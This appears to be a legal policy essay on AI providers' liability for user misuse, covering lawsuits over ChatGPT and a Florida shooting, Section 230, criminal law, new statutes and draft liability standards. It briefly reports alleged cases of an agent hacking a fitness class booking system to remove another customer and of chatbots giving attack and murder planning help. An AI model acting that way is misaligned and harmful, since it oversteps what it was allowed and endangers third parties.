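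A 1992 Florida Supreme Court decision supports Joshi's case. It held that a company whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk has a duty to reduce that risk. Her complaint concerns OpenAI's own product and what it told the gunman, so she can argue that the company did more than fail to control a stranger. OpenAI has also relied on the First Amendment. Joshi has told the court that it can't shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

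The plaintiff also has to prove causation. Her complaint calls ChatGPT's unsafe condition a "substantial factor" in the harm, CyberScoop reports. OpenAI could reply that the gunman would have found instructions for a Glock elsewhere in seconds. That reply is weaker for advice about when and where to find a crowd, because ChatGPT would have tailored that advice to his plan.

A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed another suit in August, according to Cross (2026), in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*.

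### Notice and reasonable design

Each of these plaintiffs has to prove that OpenAI should have foreseen this kind of attack and that a reasonable company would have designed the product differently. Figures on harmful use can help prove both, but the plaintiffs don't need to know what share of ChatGPT's use is harmful.

Earlier incidents are evidence of notice, meaning the company had reason to know of a danger. Courts already reason this way about landlords. If robbers have attacked three people in a car park in a year, its owner may have to install lights, even if 200,000 other visitors parked safely. Similarly, a plaintiff could point to earlier attackers who had consulted ChatGPT. Three similar attacks would be better evidence than 100,000 scam emails, because they would show that this particular danger was real.

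A provider has even stronger notice when it knows about a specific user. Families of people killed and injured at a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 are also suing OpenAI. The company has said that it banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content and considered telling the police, but decided that the account showed no imminent and credible threat. OpenAI will find it harder to argue in this case that it had no warning, so the dispute is more likely to be about whether its threshold for calling the police was reasonable.

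Suppose Provider B, the very large provider, flags 10,000 conversations about shooting people in a month, and five of them come from users planning an attack. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them all would take 2,500 hours, or the work of about 16 full-time employees. A court could easily find that a company of B's size should review them. Sending all 10,000 to the police would be less reasonable, because 1,999 out of every 2,000 people reported would be novelists, hunters, frightened students or others with no plan to hurt anyone. The useful share here is the fraction of flagged conversations that are dangerous, because it determines what B can sensibly do with them.

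The safeguard failure rate is good evidence about design. If a rival's model refuses 95% of requests for help with planning an attack and B's refuses 60%, a plaintiff can argue that B could have built better safeguards. Florida courts ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Plaintiffs don't have to prove that a safer design existed, though such proof helps.

Another suit alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and gave her a "personalized plan" to murder him and escape punishment, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. The suit's main complaint is that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety. This is an argument about design, so the number of other users who plotted murders would add little to it.

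The law professor Ryan Calo thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if judges see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo expects this to be difficult while companies are still working out what normal safety practice is.

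AI agents can also do harm that nobody intended. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The user may not have meant to break the law, so a count of deliberate misuse could leave the case out. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred anyone who developed or used an AI system from defending a suit by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

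### Section 230 and what a model writes

Section 230 has shielded platforms from suits over other people's content, but it doesn't protect anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content. Joshi's complaint relies on this limit. She argues that ChatGPT composes its own replies, so OpenAI helps create them and isn't just hosting a user's words.

The argument for immunity under Section 230 is that a model only recombines other people's writing in response to a user's request. Courts have protected search engines that automatically display extracts from websites. But those extracts still contain the websites' words, while a model can write a plan that nobody has written before. At the 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated text of this kind, though his remark wasn't a ruling.

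The answer could vary with the task. A user who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in his own threatening letter has supplied nearly all of the illegal content, but if he asks it to write the letter, the model supplies nearly all of it. In a 2008 housing case that other courts often follow, a federal appeals court asked whether a website had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. Under that test, OpenAI would have a better defence for correcting the spelling than for writing the letter.

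*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. The best-known ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, doesn't settle whether Section 230 protects chatbots, because the company didn't use that defence. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had talked extensively with one of the company's chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, though not for claims about the ideas it expressed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In July the judge refused to let the defendants appeal early, according to George Mason University (2026). The company later settled, so no higher court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

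Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over design. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a suit against Snapchat claiming that a filter displaying the user's speed encouraged teenagers to drive dangerously fast. The claim didn't depend on anything a user had posted. Joshi's argument that ChatGPT should have alerted a person is similar, because OpenAI could have built an alert system regardless of who counts as the author of ChatGPT's replies.

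### Criminal charges

Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026 over the university shooting. The company denies responsibility and says it is cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

To convict OpenAI of helping with murder, prosecutors would normally have to show that someone at the company wanted the crime to succeed. Just Security compares Backpage with FedEx to identify the evidence that matters to prosecutors: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company shaped its business around them. Backpage's staff edited illegal advertisements one by one, whereas FedEx delivered pharmacies' parcels like any others. ChatGPT's alleged help was as detailed as Backpage's, but it came from a machine, apparently without any employee knowing.

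The federal government has shown little interest in applying existing law more broadly. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that developers of "neutral tools" who have no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse. He was speaking about digital assets, though he described the law as technology-neutral, and his statement doesn't bind Florida.

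Recklessness is a more plausible basis for charges. Just Security's example is *People v. Knoller* (2007), a California case about two large dogs that killed a neighbour in an apartment-building hallway. Their keeper had been warned repeatedly, and the dogs had threatened people or escaped her control about 30 times. She knew she couldn't hold them, but she still walked them without muzzles. The earlier incidents mattered because they showed what she knew, and it would have been no defence that most walks passed peacefully.

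According to Just Security, the equivalent for an AI developer would be to receive repeated, credible warnings that people were using its model for specific, imminent and serious harm, and then decide not to adopt feasible and widely recognised safeguards. Just Security considers the overall risk of such charges low at present.

German law may be stricter. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) asked public prosecutors and legal scholars to analyse how the law applies when users generate child sexual abuse images. The two groups worked separately on a series of scenarios and then resolved their differences. In Germany only people can commit crimes, so the defendant would be whoever is legally responsible for the model, such as a company's representative or an independent developer.

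A German prosecutor has to prove intent, but conditional intent is enough. This roughly means that the developer foresaw the crime and accepted the risk, even without wanting the images to exist. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that a developer with state-of-the-art moderation is unlikely to be guilty of aiding and abetting. Weak or missing moderation may show that the developer accepted the risk.

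Protections have to be up to date when the user gets access to the model. This means at download for a downloadable model and at every request for a service the developer runs, so a service's filter that was good enough in January may not be in June.

Terms of service that ban abuse images don't protect the developer and may even show that he foresaw them. His technical expertise can count against him for the same reason. Someone who modifies another company's model and releases it generally takes on most of the liability. A developer who knowingly sells users' abuse images as data could be guilty of distributing them himself.

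On this analysis, the people running B could face a greater risk of criminal liability than those running A, the small provider, even though B's share of harmful use is far lower. If both models can make such images, the fact that A's model refuses 99% of attempts suggests that its operators didn't accept the risk, while B's lack of protections suggests that its operators did. A large volume of known abuse would strengthen the case against B. But this is a group of experts' reading of the statutes, and German courts may disagree. It also covers only one crime, which Germany can prosecute even when it happens abroad and involves no Germans.

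### What the new statutes measure

Legislators have mostly avoided both share and volume.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's proposal on chatbots and crime | The attorney general is seeking legislation | Conduct: a chatbot takes part in a crime |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Computing power, revenue and severity of harm |
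| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Computing power, revenue and severity of harm |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Capability, presumed from computing power |
| Take It Down Act (US) | Removal duty in force since May 2026 | Conduct: publishing an image or failing to remove it |
| EU ban on undressing tools | In force since the start of December 2026 | The kind of tool |
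| California's AB 621 on deepfake pornography | In force since January 2026 | Primary purpose and knowing help |
| Texas's AI governance act | In force since January 2026 | The developer's intent |

Florida's proposal would penalise companies whose chatbots "participate in criminal activity", in Law360's words. A single crime could be enough for a penalty. The proposal's reach depends heavily on what "participate" means, because a chatbot that explains how a pistol works has done much less than one that recommends a time to attack.

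SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it.

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Many smaller incidents therefore don't meet the definition, however large the total volume of harm. If a million fraudsters each used B's model to steal $2,000, victims would lose $2 billion, but no single theft would come near $1 billion. The definition also covers only certain dangers, including expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons.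 It covers a cyberattack when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack by a hacker who closely directs the model might fall outside it.

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a rule specifically for misuse. Harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. These conditions are close to what Joshi must prove in Florida. The governor and legislature then agreed on amendments that brought the act much closer to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

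Computing power appeals to legislators mainly because it is easy to measure before anyone has misused a model. It is a poor proxy for misuse, because a small model can write convincing scam emails. Revenue shows which companies can afford safeguards, but it is a weak guide to which ones need them.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Commission can also designate a model below that level, based partly on how many people and businesses use it. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

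*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the EU AI Act itself gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents. By contrast, a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets out extensive measures to prevent misuse. The act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education or courts, won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

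The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability to the victim because someone else's act also contributed to the damage. This rule could help people injured when someone misuses a defective AI product, though they still have to prove the defect. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but someone who only lost money to a scam can't claim under it.

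The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. This duty is the same however many requests a platform receives, though a large platform will have more chances to break it. The removal duty covers services that mainly provide a forum for users' content, so X has to remove the kind of images that Grok posted there. A chatbot that only creates an image and shows it privately to one user probably isn't covered.

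Laws against undressing tools apply to the toolmaker. AB 621 lets victims and prosecutors sue services whose primary purpose is to create sexual deepfakes, along with companies that knowingly help them. A company that keeps supplying such a service for more than 30 days after a public prosecutor has given it evidence is presumed to be helping knowingly. Of the tests in these statutes, "primary purpose" is the closest to one based on share. An app that undresses people in 95% of its pictures would have trouble claiming another purpose. A general image generator where 1% of pictures are sexual deepfakes would probably fall outside the definition, regardless of how many such pictures it made. The generator's provider could still be liable under AB 621 if it knowingly provided services to the undressing app.

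Legislators consider the volume of harmful use when they set penalties. A Minnesota bill introduced in 2025 proposed penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use of an undressing tool, so 1,000 uses could cost its operator up to $500 million.

### Bills that would limit liability

Texas has already limited liability under its own AI statute. The act forbids developing a system with the sole intent of producing child abuse images or unlawful deepfakes, or deploying one in a way that intentionally encourages crime. But a developer isn't liable under the act merely because another person used its system in a prohibited way. A company in B's position would therefore not be liable under the act even if it knew about the 100,000 harmful requests it serves each month, though victims could still sue it for ordinary negligence.

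In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in Congress. The bill would protect AI developers from civil suits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals make mistakes with their products. Developers would have to publish technical details and known limitations, and would lose the protection if they were reckless. Lummis argues that developers need predictable rules and that professionals should remain responsible for the advice they give. Her argument makes sense for doctors, who can lose their licences and usually have insurance to pay the patient, but it wouldn't justify similar protection for developers when anonymous fraudsters misuse their products, because fraudsters have no licence to lose and no insurance to pay victims.

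An Illinois bill introduced in 2026, SB 3444, would go further by shielding developers of the most expensive models from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 people, unless the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that this approach reduces serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology, and helps avoid a patchwork of state rules.

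A common national rule would be simpler to follow. But publishing a report is much easier than preventing misuse, and a developer that had merely been careless about a catastrophe would owe its victims nothing. The bill would also remove liability for the largest disasters but keep it for smaller ones, which is hard to defend unless regulators inspect the developer's safeguards closely enough to replace the pressure from lawsuits.

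The White House has recommended that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use, which would have a broader effect because it isn't limited to professionals or catastrophes. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would instead treat AI systems as products and let people harmed by defective ones sue in federal court. Developers would be liable for unreasonable design and inadequate warnings, regardless of how many of their users do harm.

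## Drafting a standard and applying it to AI providers

American policy on misuse liability is changing quickly. The White House had recommended that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use, but by October 2026 the Trump administration had embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Congresswoman Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing more bills (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare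 AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*).

Whoever drafts the final text will have to decide what makes a provider liable for misuse. It could be the share or volume of harmful use, poor controls, a high safeguard failure rate, or some combination of these.

### Four more invented providers

The assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, and the app turns photographs of real people into fake nude pictures. The small service is a chatbot with weak protections. The fourth company only releases an open-weight model, so it has no records of how people use the model.

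| Per day | Assistant | Undressing app | Small service | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests fulfilled | 1,000,000,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | Unknown |
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 50,000 | 190,000 | 10,000 | Unknown |
| Share of harmful use | 0.005% | 95% | 1% | Unknown |
| Harmful requests attempted | 1,000,000 | 190,000 | 12,500 | Unknown |
| Attempts blocked | 95% | 0% | 20% | Unknown |

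Suppose a statute sets a share threshold of 10% harmful use and a volume threshold of 20,000 harmful requests a day. The assistant exceeds only the volume threshold, while the app exceeds both. The small service exceeds neither, although its share of harmful use is 200 times the assistant's and it blocks only a fifth of attempts at misuse.

Provider B from the earlier example would also stay under both thresholds even if it had no protections, with about 3,300 harmful requests a day and a share of 0.01%. Provider A would exceed the share threshold, with a share of 30%, despite blocking 99% of attempts.

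Any of these rules needs a definition of a harmful request that reviewers can apply. A statute could define a request as harmful if a careful reader of the whole conversation would conclude that the user made it in order to commit a listed crime. Limiting the definition to listed crimes would exclude lawful requests that only break a provider's own rules.

### A share threshold

> If more than 10% of the requests a provider fulfils in a quarter are harmful, the provider is liable for the harm that users do with the responses.

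This rule excuses large firms. The assistant could fulfil 100 million harmful requests a day, 2,000 times as many as it does now, before reaching the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% would make the small service liable, but the assistant could still fulfil five million a day.

Supporters can reply that the threshold is meant to identify businesses that depend on crime, and that negligence law can deal with everyone else. This works only if the legislature adds that staying under the threshold is no defence to other claims. Otherwise the AI provider's lawyers will argue that lawmakers have already decided how much misuse is acceptable.

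Numerical share thresholds are rare in proposals for AI. California's law on deepfake pornography comes close with a test based on a service's primary purpose, but it leaves courts to decide what proportion of use shows that purpose.

### A volume threshold

> A provider that fulfils more than 20,000 harmful requests a day, averaged over a quarter, is liable for the harm that users do with the responses.

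To comply, the assistant would have to cut its failure rate from 5% to 2%. The small service could stop blocking harmful requests altogether and still comply, because it receives only 12,500 of them a day. Critics can fairly say that this standard punishes the assistant for being popular.

The rule would also cover ordinary help. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that makes sending email so efficient that someone spreading malware can reach many more computers. He finds it implausible that the developer should be liable just for releasing the model.

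The best reply is that 50,000 misuses a day are a public problem however many honest customers the assistant has. This strongly supports requiring the assistant's provider to report on misuse and undergo audits, but it is a weaker argument for making the provider pay damages regardless of how careful it was.

The closest proposals for AI base liability on the severity of a single disaster instead of a running total. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for any catastrophic harm their models cause, so victims wouldn't have to prove a defect. If several such developers were involved, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. But if the assistant's harmful requests were all small scams, they would probably never count as a catastrophe, even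 at 18 million a year.

Anthropic has reportedly given lawmakers a draft bill that would limit government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks, apparently with a threshold of 50 people. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics said this would let technology companies dictate an acceptable body count. Any numerical threshold for deaths or injuries is open to that objection. A legislature can partly answer it by using the number only to decide when extra duties or powers begin, so a company is still liable if its carelessness injures one person.

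Exempting small companies causes the opposite problem. The Vermont Legislature's *H.792* (2026) leaves small businesses out of its definition of an AI "deployer", and a business is small if it has fewer than 20 employees or fewer than 10,000 users. Five people could run the undressing app without counting as deployers, though they might still count as developers if they had substantially modified the model.

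### A duty to keep adequate controls

> A provider must take reasonable measures, in proportion to the risk, to prevent, detect and stop misuse. If it does not, it is liable for the harm those measures would have prevented.

The app has no such measures, so it fails. The assistant blocks 95% of attempts, and a plaintiff would have to identify an affordable precaution that its developer neglected. The small service is harder to judge because the result depends on what a court compares it with.

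*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) describes two possible standards. Under one of them, reasonable care, a court asks what a prudent developer would do, and copying the rest of the industry is no excuse if the whole industry is careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from 1932, when an American court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio receiver aboard. Tugboats commonly lacked one, but the court reasoned that a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo.

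Customary care, the standard for doctors and lawyers, makes a professional liable only for departing from established practice. If most small chatbots block only a fifth of attempted misuse, the small service might meet this standard and still fail to take reasonable care. Choi thinks customary care may suit AI better while methods are changing quickly. Courts could still punish obviously unacceptable practices, and he recommends compiling a list of the worst ones, as government and industry bodies have begun to do for cybersecurity.

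Many AI proposals include a version of a controls duty. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for developers' liability. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing certain models that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, according to LegiPlex's summary. In September 2026, US senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Kierans and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, where operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate.

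Companies may produce paperwork instead of improving safety. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry, where serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The lawyer Elena Gurevich similarly warns that the Illinois bill OpenAI supported reduces liability to "compliance rituals", according to PPC Land. TD Bank had an anti-money-laundering programme but left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored.

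A legislature can make it riskier for developers to file empty paperwork. A version of the RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate required a developer to describe its safety protocol in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it, and to name senior staff responsible for compliance. But a developer could follow a useless protocol, so someone also has to test whether the controls work.

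### A limit on the safeguard failure rate

> In tests that an approved examiner runs each quarter, a provider's service must not fulfil more than 10% of harmful requests.

If the tests match real use, the assistant passes at 5%, while the small service fails at 80% and the app at 100%. The number of honest customers does not affect the result. Provider A passes at 1%, and Provider B fails if it has no protections.

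The result depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose 50,000 fraudsters each ask the assistant for a scam message in 20 different ways, and each succeeds once. The assistant has refused 95% of a million requests, yet every fraudster has a scam message. It would be better to give the examiner a fixed number of hours for each criminal task and count how many tasks he completes.

Tests are also more reliable than a provider's records of real attempts. The provider can count the 950,000 requests its assistant blocks each day but may miss most of the 50,000 that succeed. If it later detects 10,000 of those, its records will show a failure rate of about 1%, when the actual rate is 5%.

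The most serious objection is that a model can pass by refusing everything. The examiner should therefore also send harmless requests that resemble misuse, such as a nurse's question about dangerous doses, and fail a provider that refuses too many. The permitted failure rate on harmful requests should be lower for more severe harms, since 10% is far more alarming for biological weapons than for fake concert tickets. The examiner also has to keep changing the questions, or providers will train their models to refuse those specific questions.

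Proposals for AI more often require testing than set a maximum failure rate. The Democrats' bills would require independent tests of advanced systems. Under a product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute, courts deciding whether a model is defective would have to consider testing before release, along with safety protocols and human control mechanisms. Choi points out that, according to the US government's voluntary framework for AI risk, there is no consensus on reliable ways to measure that risk. Letting a regulator set and revise the limits would therefore be more sensible than writing 10% into a statute.

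### A combined rule

> 1. A court may consider what share of a provider's fulfilled requests and of its revenue came from harmful use when deciding whether the provider meant to help criminals.
> 2. A provider that fails to take reasonable measures against misuse is liable for the harm that those measures would have prevented.
> 3. A provider that fulfils more than 20,000 harmful requests a day must report on misuse every quarter and undergo an independent audit every year. Every provider must report grave incidents promptly.
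> 4. The penalty for failing to take reasonable measures depends on the number and severity of the harmful requests that those measures would have stopped.

The app's 95% share is strong evidence that its operators meant to help people make illegal pictures. They would also be liable for having no controls.

The small service's 1% share is weak evidence of its purpose, but its controls are probably inadequate. If reasonable measures would have blocked 90% of the 12,500 daily attempts, 1,250 harmful requests a day would have succeeded instead of 10,000. The penalty would cover the extra 8,750, so at $10 each the service would owe $87,500 a day.

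The assistant's provider would owe nothing while its controls were adequate, but it would have to report on misuse and undergo audits because of the assistant's volume. If auditors found that the provider had neglected a reasonable measure that would have stopped 10,000 harmful requests a day, it would owe $100,000 a day.

Victims of other harmful requests to the assistant would get nothing from it. A legislature could charge providers a small fee for each harmful request and pay the money to victims, though this would give providers another reason to undercount those requests.

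Four provisions are harder to follow than one number, and companies may also complain about that. But only poor controls would trigger liability under this Act, and most small providers would never reach the reporting threshold. The rule would be less predictable than a threshold because courts would have to decide which measures are reasonable. I think that is acceptable, since both simple thresholds would let the small service go on blocking almost nothing.

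The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, has several of the same parts. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), large developers of advanced models would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and undergo outside audits, and they would face civil penalties.

### Who has to prove the numbers?

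Each rule needs someone to measure, someone to check, and a decision about who loses if the evidence is missing.

| Rule | Who measures | Who checks | Who has the burden of proof | If the provider didn't measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share threshold | Provider | Auditor, who draws the sample | Plaintiff, until there are signs that the service caters to criminals | The court may assume that the share is too high |
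| Volume threshold | Provider | Auditor, with records of total use | Provider, if its total use is large | The regulator uses the highest plausible estimate |
| Controls duty | Provider, by testing its controls | Auditor | Plaintiff in a lawsuit; provider before a regulator | The omission is evidence of poor controls |
| Failure-rate limit | Outside examiner | Regulator, by repeating some tests | Provider | A provider that refuses the tests fails |
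| Combined rule | Provider and examiner | Auditor | Plaintiff for purpose; otherwise as for controls | The provider can't rely on a low share or volume, and the omission is evidence of poor controls |

In an ordinary negligence suit, the victim has to show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. If there are signs that a service caters to criminals, a statute could shift the burden of proof on the share of harmful use to the provider, as Judge Posner shifted the burden in *Aimster*.

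A volume rule should require providers to sample their requests, because a provider that never counts harmful ones can always deny that it has fulfilled 20,000 in a day. This duty should depend on total use, which is easy to count. A provider that fulfils fewer than 20,000 requests a day can't reach the threshold, so it could be exempt from sampling for this purpose.

Using the highest plausible estimate gives providers a reason to sample more. If reviewers find ten harmful requests in a random 1,000 from the small service, the true share could be as high as about 1.8%. That is 18,000 harmful requests a day, which is still under the threshold. A random 1,000 from the assistant would probably contain none, which is consistent with a share of up to 0.3%, or three million a day. The assistant's provider would have to pay for a much larger sample to lower that estimate. Both calculations assume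 the reviewers make no mistakes, so an auditor would also have to check their labels.

Victims also have trouble proving causation. Suppose the assistant switches off its fraud detector and a user then cheats someone. The victim may be unable to prove that the detector would have caught that message. Ramakrishnan discusses a 1998 federal decision, *Zuchowicz v. United States*, that could help. The court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

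Ramakrishnan also suggests extra damages for a developer that loses a lawsuit and failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or failed to hire credible outside investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable for failing to hire such investigators. He doubts that these penalties would fully overcome a company's incentive not to look for harm.

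None of these presumptions should replace proof of intent in a criminal case. A provider's failure to count may be suspicious, but prosecutors would still have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

### Audits and privacy

An audit's reliability depends on the auditor's independence. SB 1047 would have required each developer to hire its own auditor every year, which would have given the auditor a reason to please the client. The FRONTIER Act, a bill published in July by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), defines a category of "independent verification organizations" that could do these audits.

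Finding independent experts may be hard. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded and largely staff many of the organisations that test models for dangerous abilities. He suspects that many of these experts still have a financial stake in their old employers. The organisations also rely on the companies to grant access to models voluntarily. A statute could address some of these problems by having the regulator assign auditors, pay them from a fund that all large providers contribute to, and guarantee their access to models.

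Giving auditors access to conversations creates a privacy problem, even with names removed. Auditors could work on the provider's own systems without copying anything, and the provider could delete the sample after any appeal. The law could also require police to get a warrant to see the sample, unless someone was in immediate danger. The failure-rate limit avoids this problem because examiners write their own requests and don't need to read any customer's conversations.

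Kierans and colleagues cite aviation as evidence that close inspection can be compatible with innovation. Aircraft software must meet strict documentation standards throughout its life, which lets authorities audit it. They argue that this has helped the industry by reducing uncertainty about liability. But aircraft software doesn't hold millions of people's private conversations, so the comparison is more useful for a provider's test results than for its chat logs.

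### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if the company meets certain conditions. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes two versions. In the first, AI developers could accept a central regulator in exchange for full protection or firm limits on their liability. In the second, an industry or public body could publish best practices and protect companies that follow them. The second version lets a start-up try a different method at its own risk, but courts might gradually weaken the protection.

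California's SB 813, which stalled in 2025, would have used voluntary certification. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), a company would have received some protection from liability if an independent organisation certified that it met a heightened standard of care in an area such as children's safety. Senator Lummis's RISE Act also offers a safe harbour, but its condition is disclosure of technical information, as VentureBeat explains.

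Choi thinks that following recognised standards should be persuasive but not conclusive evidence of reasonable care. For misuse, a certificate could create a presumption that the provider's controls are adequate, which a victim could rebut by showing that the provider knew of a serious gap. Suppose an assistant passes an audit in January, and in March the provider's staff discover a phrase that gets around its fraud filter. If they haven't fixed the filter by May, the January certificate shouldn't protect the provider from claims by victims of scams that used that phrase.

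Hyperdimensional also proposes letting AI systems negotiate contracts that divide the risk between developers and business customers, and shielding companies that take part from lawsuits. The contracts could include compensation for outsiders. But a scam victim has no say in a contract between an AI company and its customer, so lawmakers would have to set the minimum compensation before taking away the victim's right to sue.

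### Protection for honest reporting

A provider that searches harder for misuse will find more of it, and plaintiffs will want to use what it finds. In November 2026 a White House task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

A statute could reduce the penalty for misuse when a provider finds a problem itself, reports it promptly and fixes it. A provider that reports the same broken filter every quarter without repairing it should get no reduction. The law could also bar penalties for correcting an earlier estimate in good faith, such as when a provider raises its misuse count from 50,000 to 70,000 after improving its reviewers' training.

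Even if a court doesn't treat a report as an admission of fault, victims should still be able to obtain the facts in it and evidence about the filter that failed. Staff also need protection, because they may know that a published figure is false. The Great American AI Act would prohibit retaliation against whistleblowers.

### When nobody can count

Share and volume thresholds give absurd results for the open-weight developer. Neither side can prove the share or volume of harmful use, so whoever has the burden of proof always loses. If that is the developer, nobody could release an open-weight model without risking liability. Ramakrishnan notes that such models can support independent safety research, protect privacy and reduce the market power of a few companies. These benefits would be lost if the rule in effect banned open-weight models.

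Uncertainty about use also gives developers a bad incentive. Ramakrishnan points out that victims will find it harder to prove which model a hacker used if he ran it on his own computer than if the developer has logs. A company that worries only about lawsuits might therefore prefer to release a model's weights, even though that is riskier. Under strict liability nothing offsets that advantage, but under negligence the company also has to consider that a court may find the release careless.

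A controls duty can work here if courts apply it to what the developer knew and did before release, including whether it tested what the model could help criminals do and whether it gave defenders early access. A failure-rate test could also let the examiner spend, say, $1,000 trying to remove the model's protections. If the model refuses 95% of harmful requests at release but only 3% after an afternoon's work, 3% is the more realistic figure.

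The law also has to specify when someone else's changes to a model relieve its developer of responsibility. Ramakrishnan describes a university that obtains a model's weights and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases. He thinks the developer shouldn't be liable for a resulting misdiagnosis unless it had reason to expect carelessness. Removing a safety filter is different, because any developer of an open-weight model should expect some users to try.

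The word "unforeseeably" in a statute could decide such a case. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the product liability bill treats the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably" alters the model, but the statement of purpose in the institute's full text mentions only substantial alteration. Without "unforeseeably", a developer could argue that its responsibility had passed to anyone who removed the filter.

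Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a company that hosts the model for customers can sample requests, test its filters and close accounts, so a legislature could apply the combined rule to the company's service.
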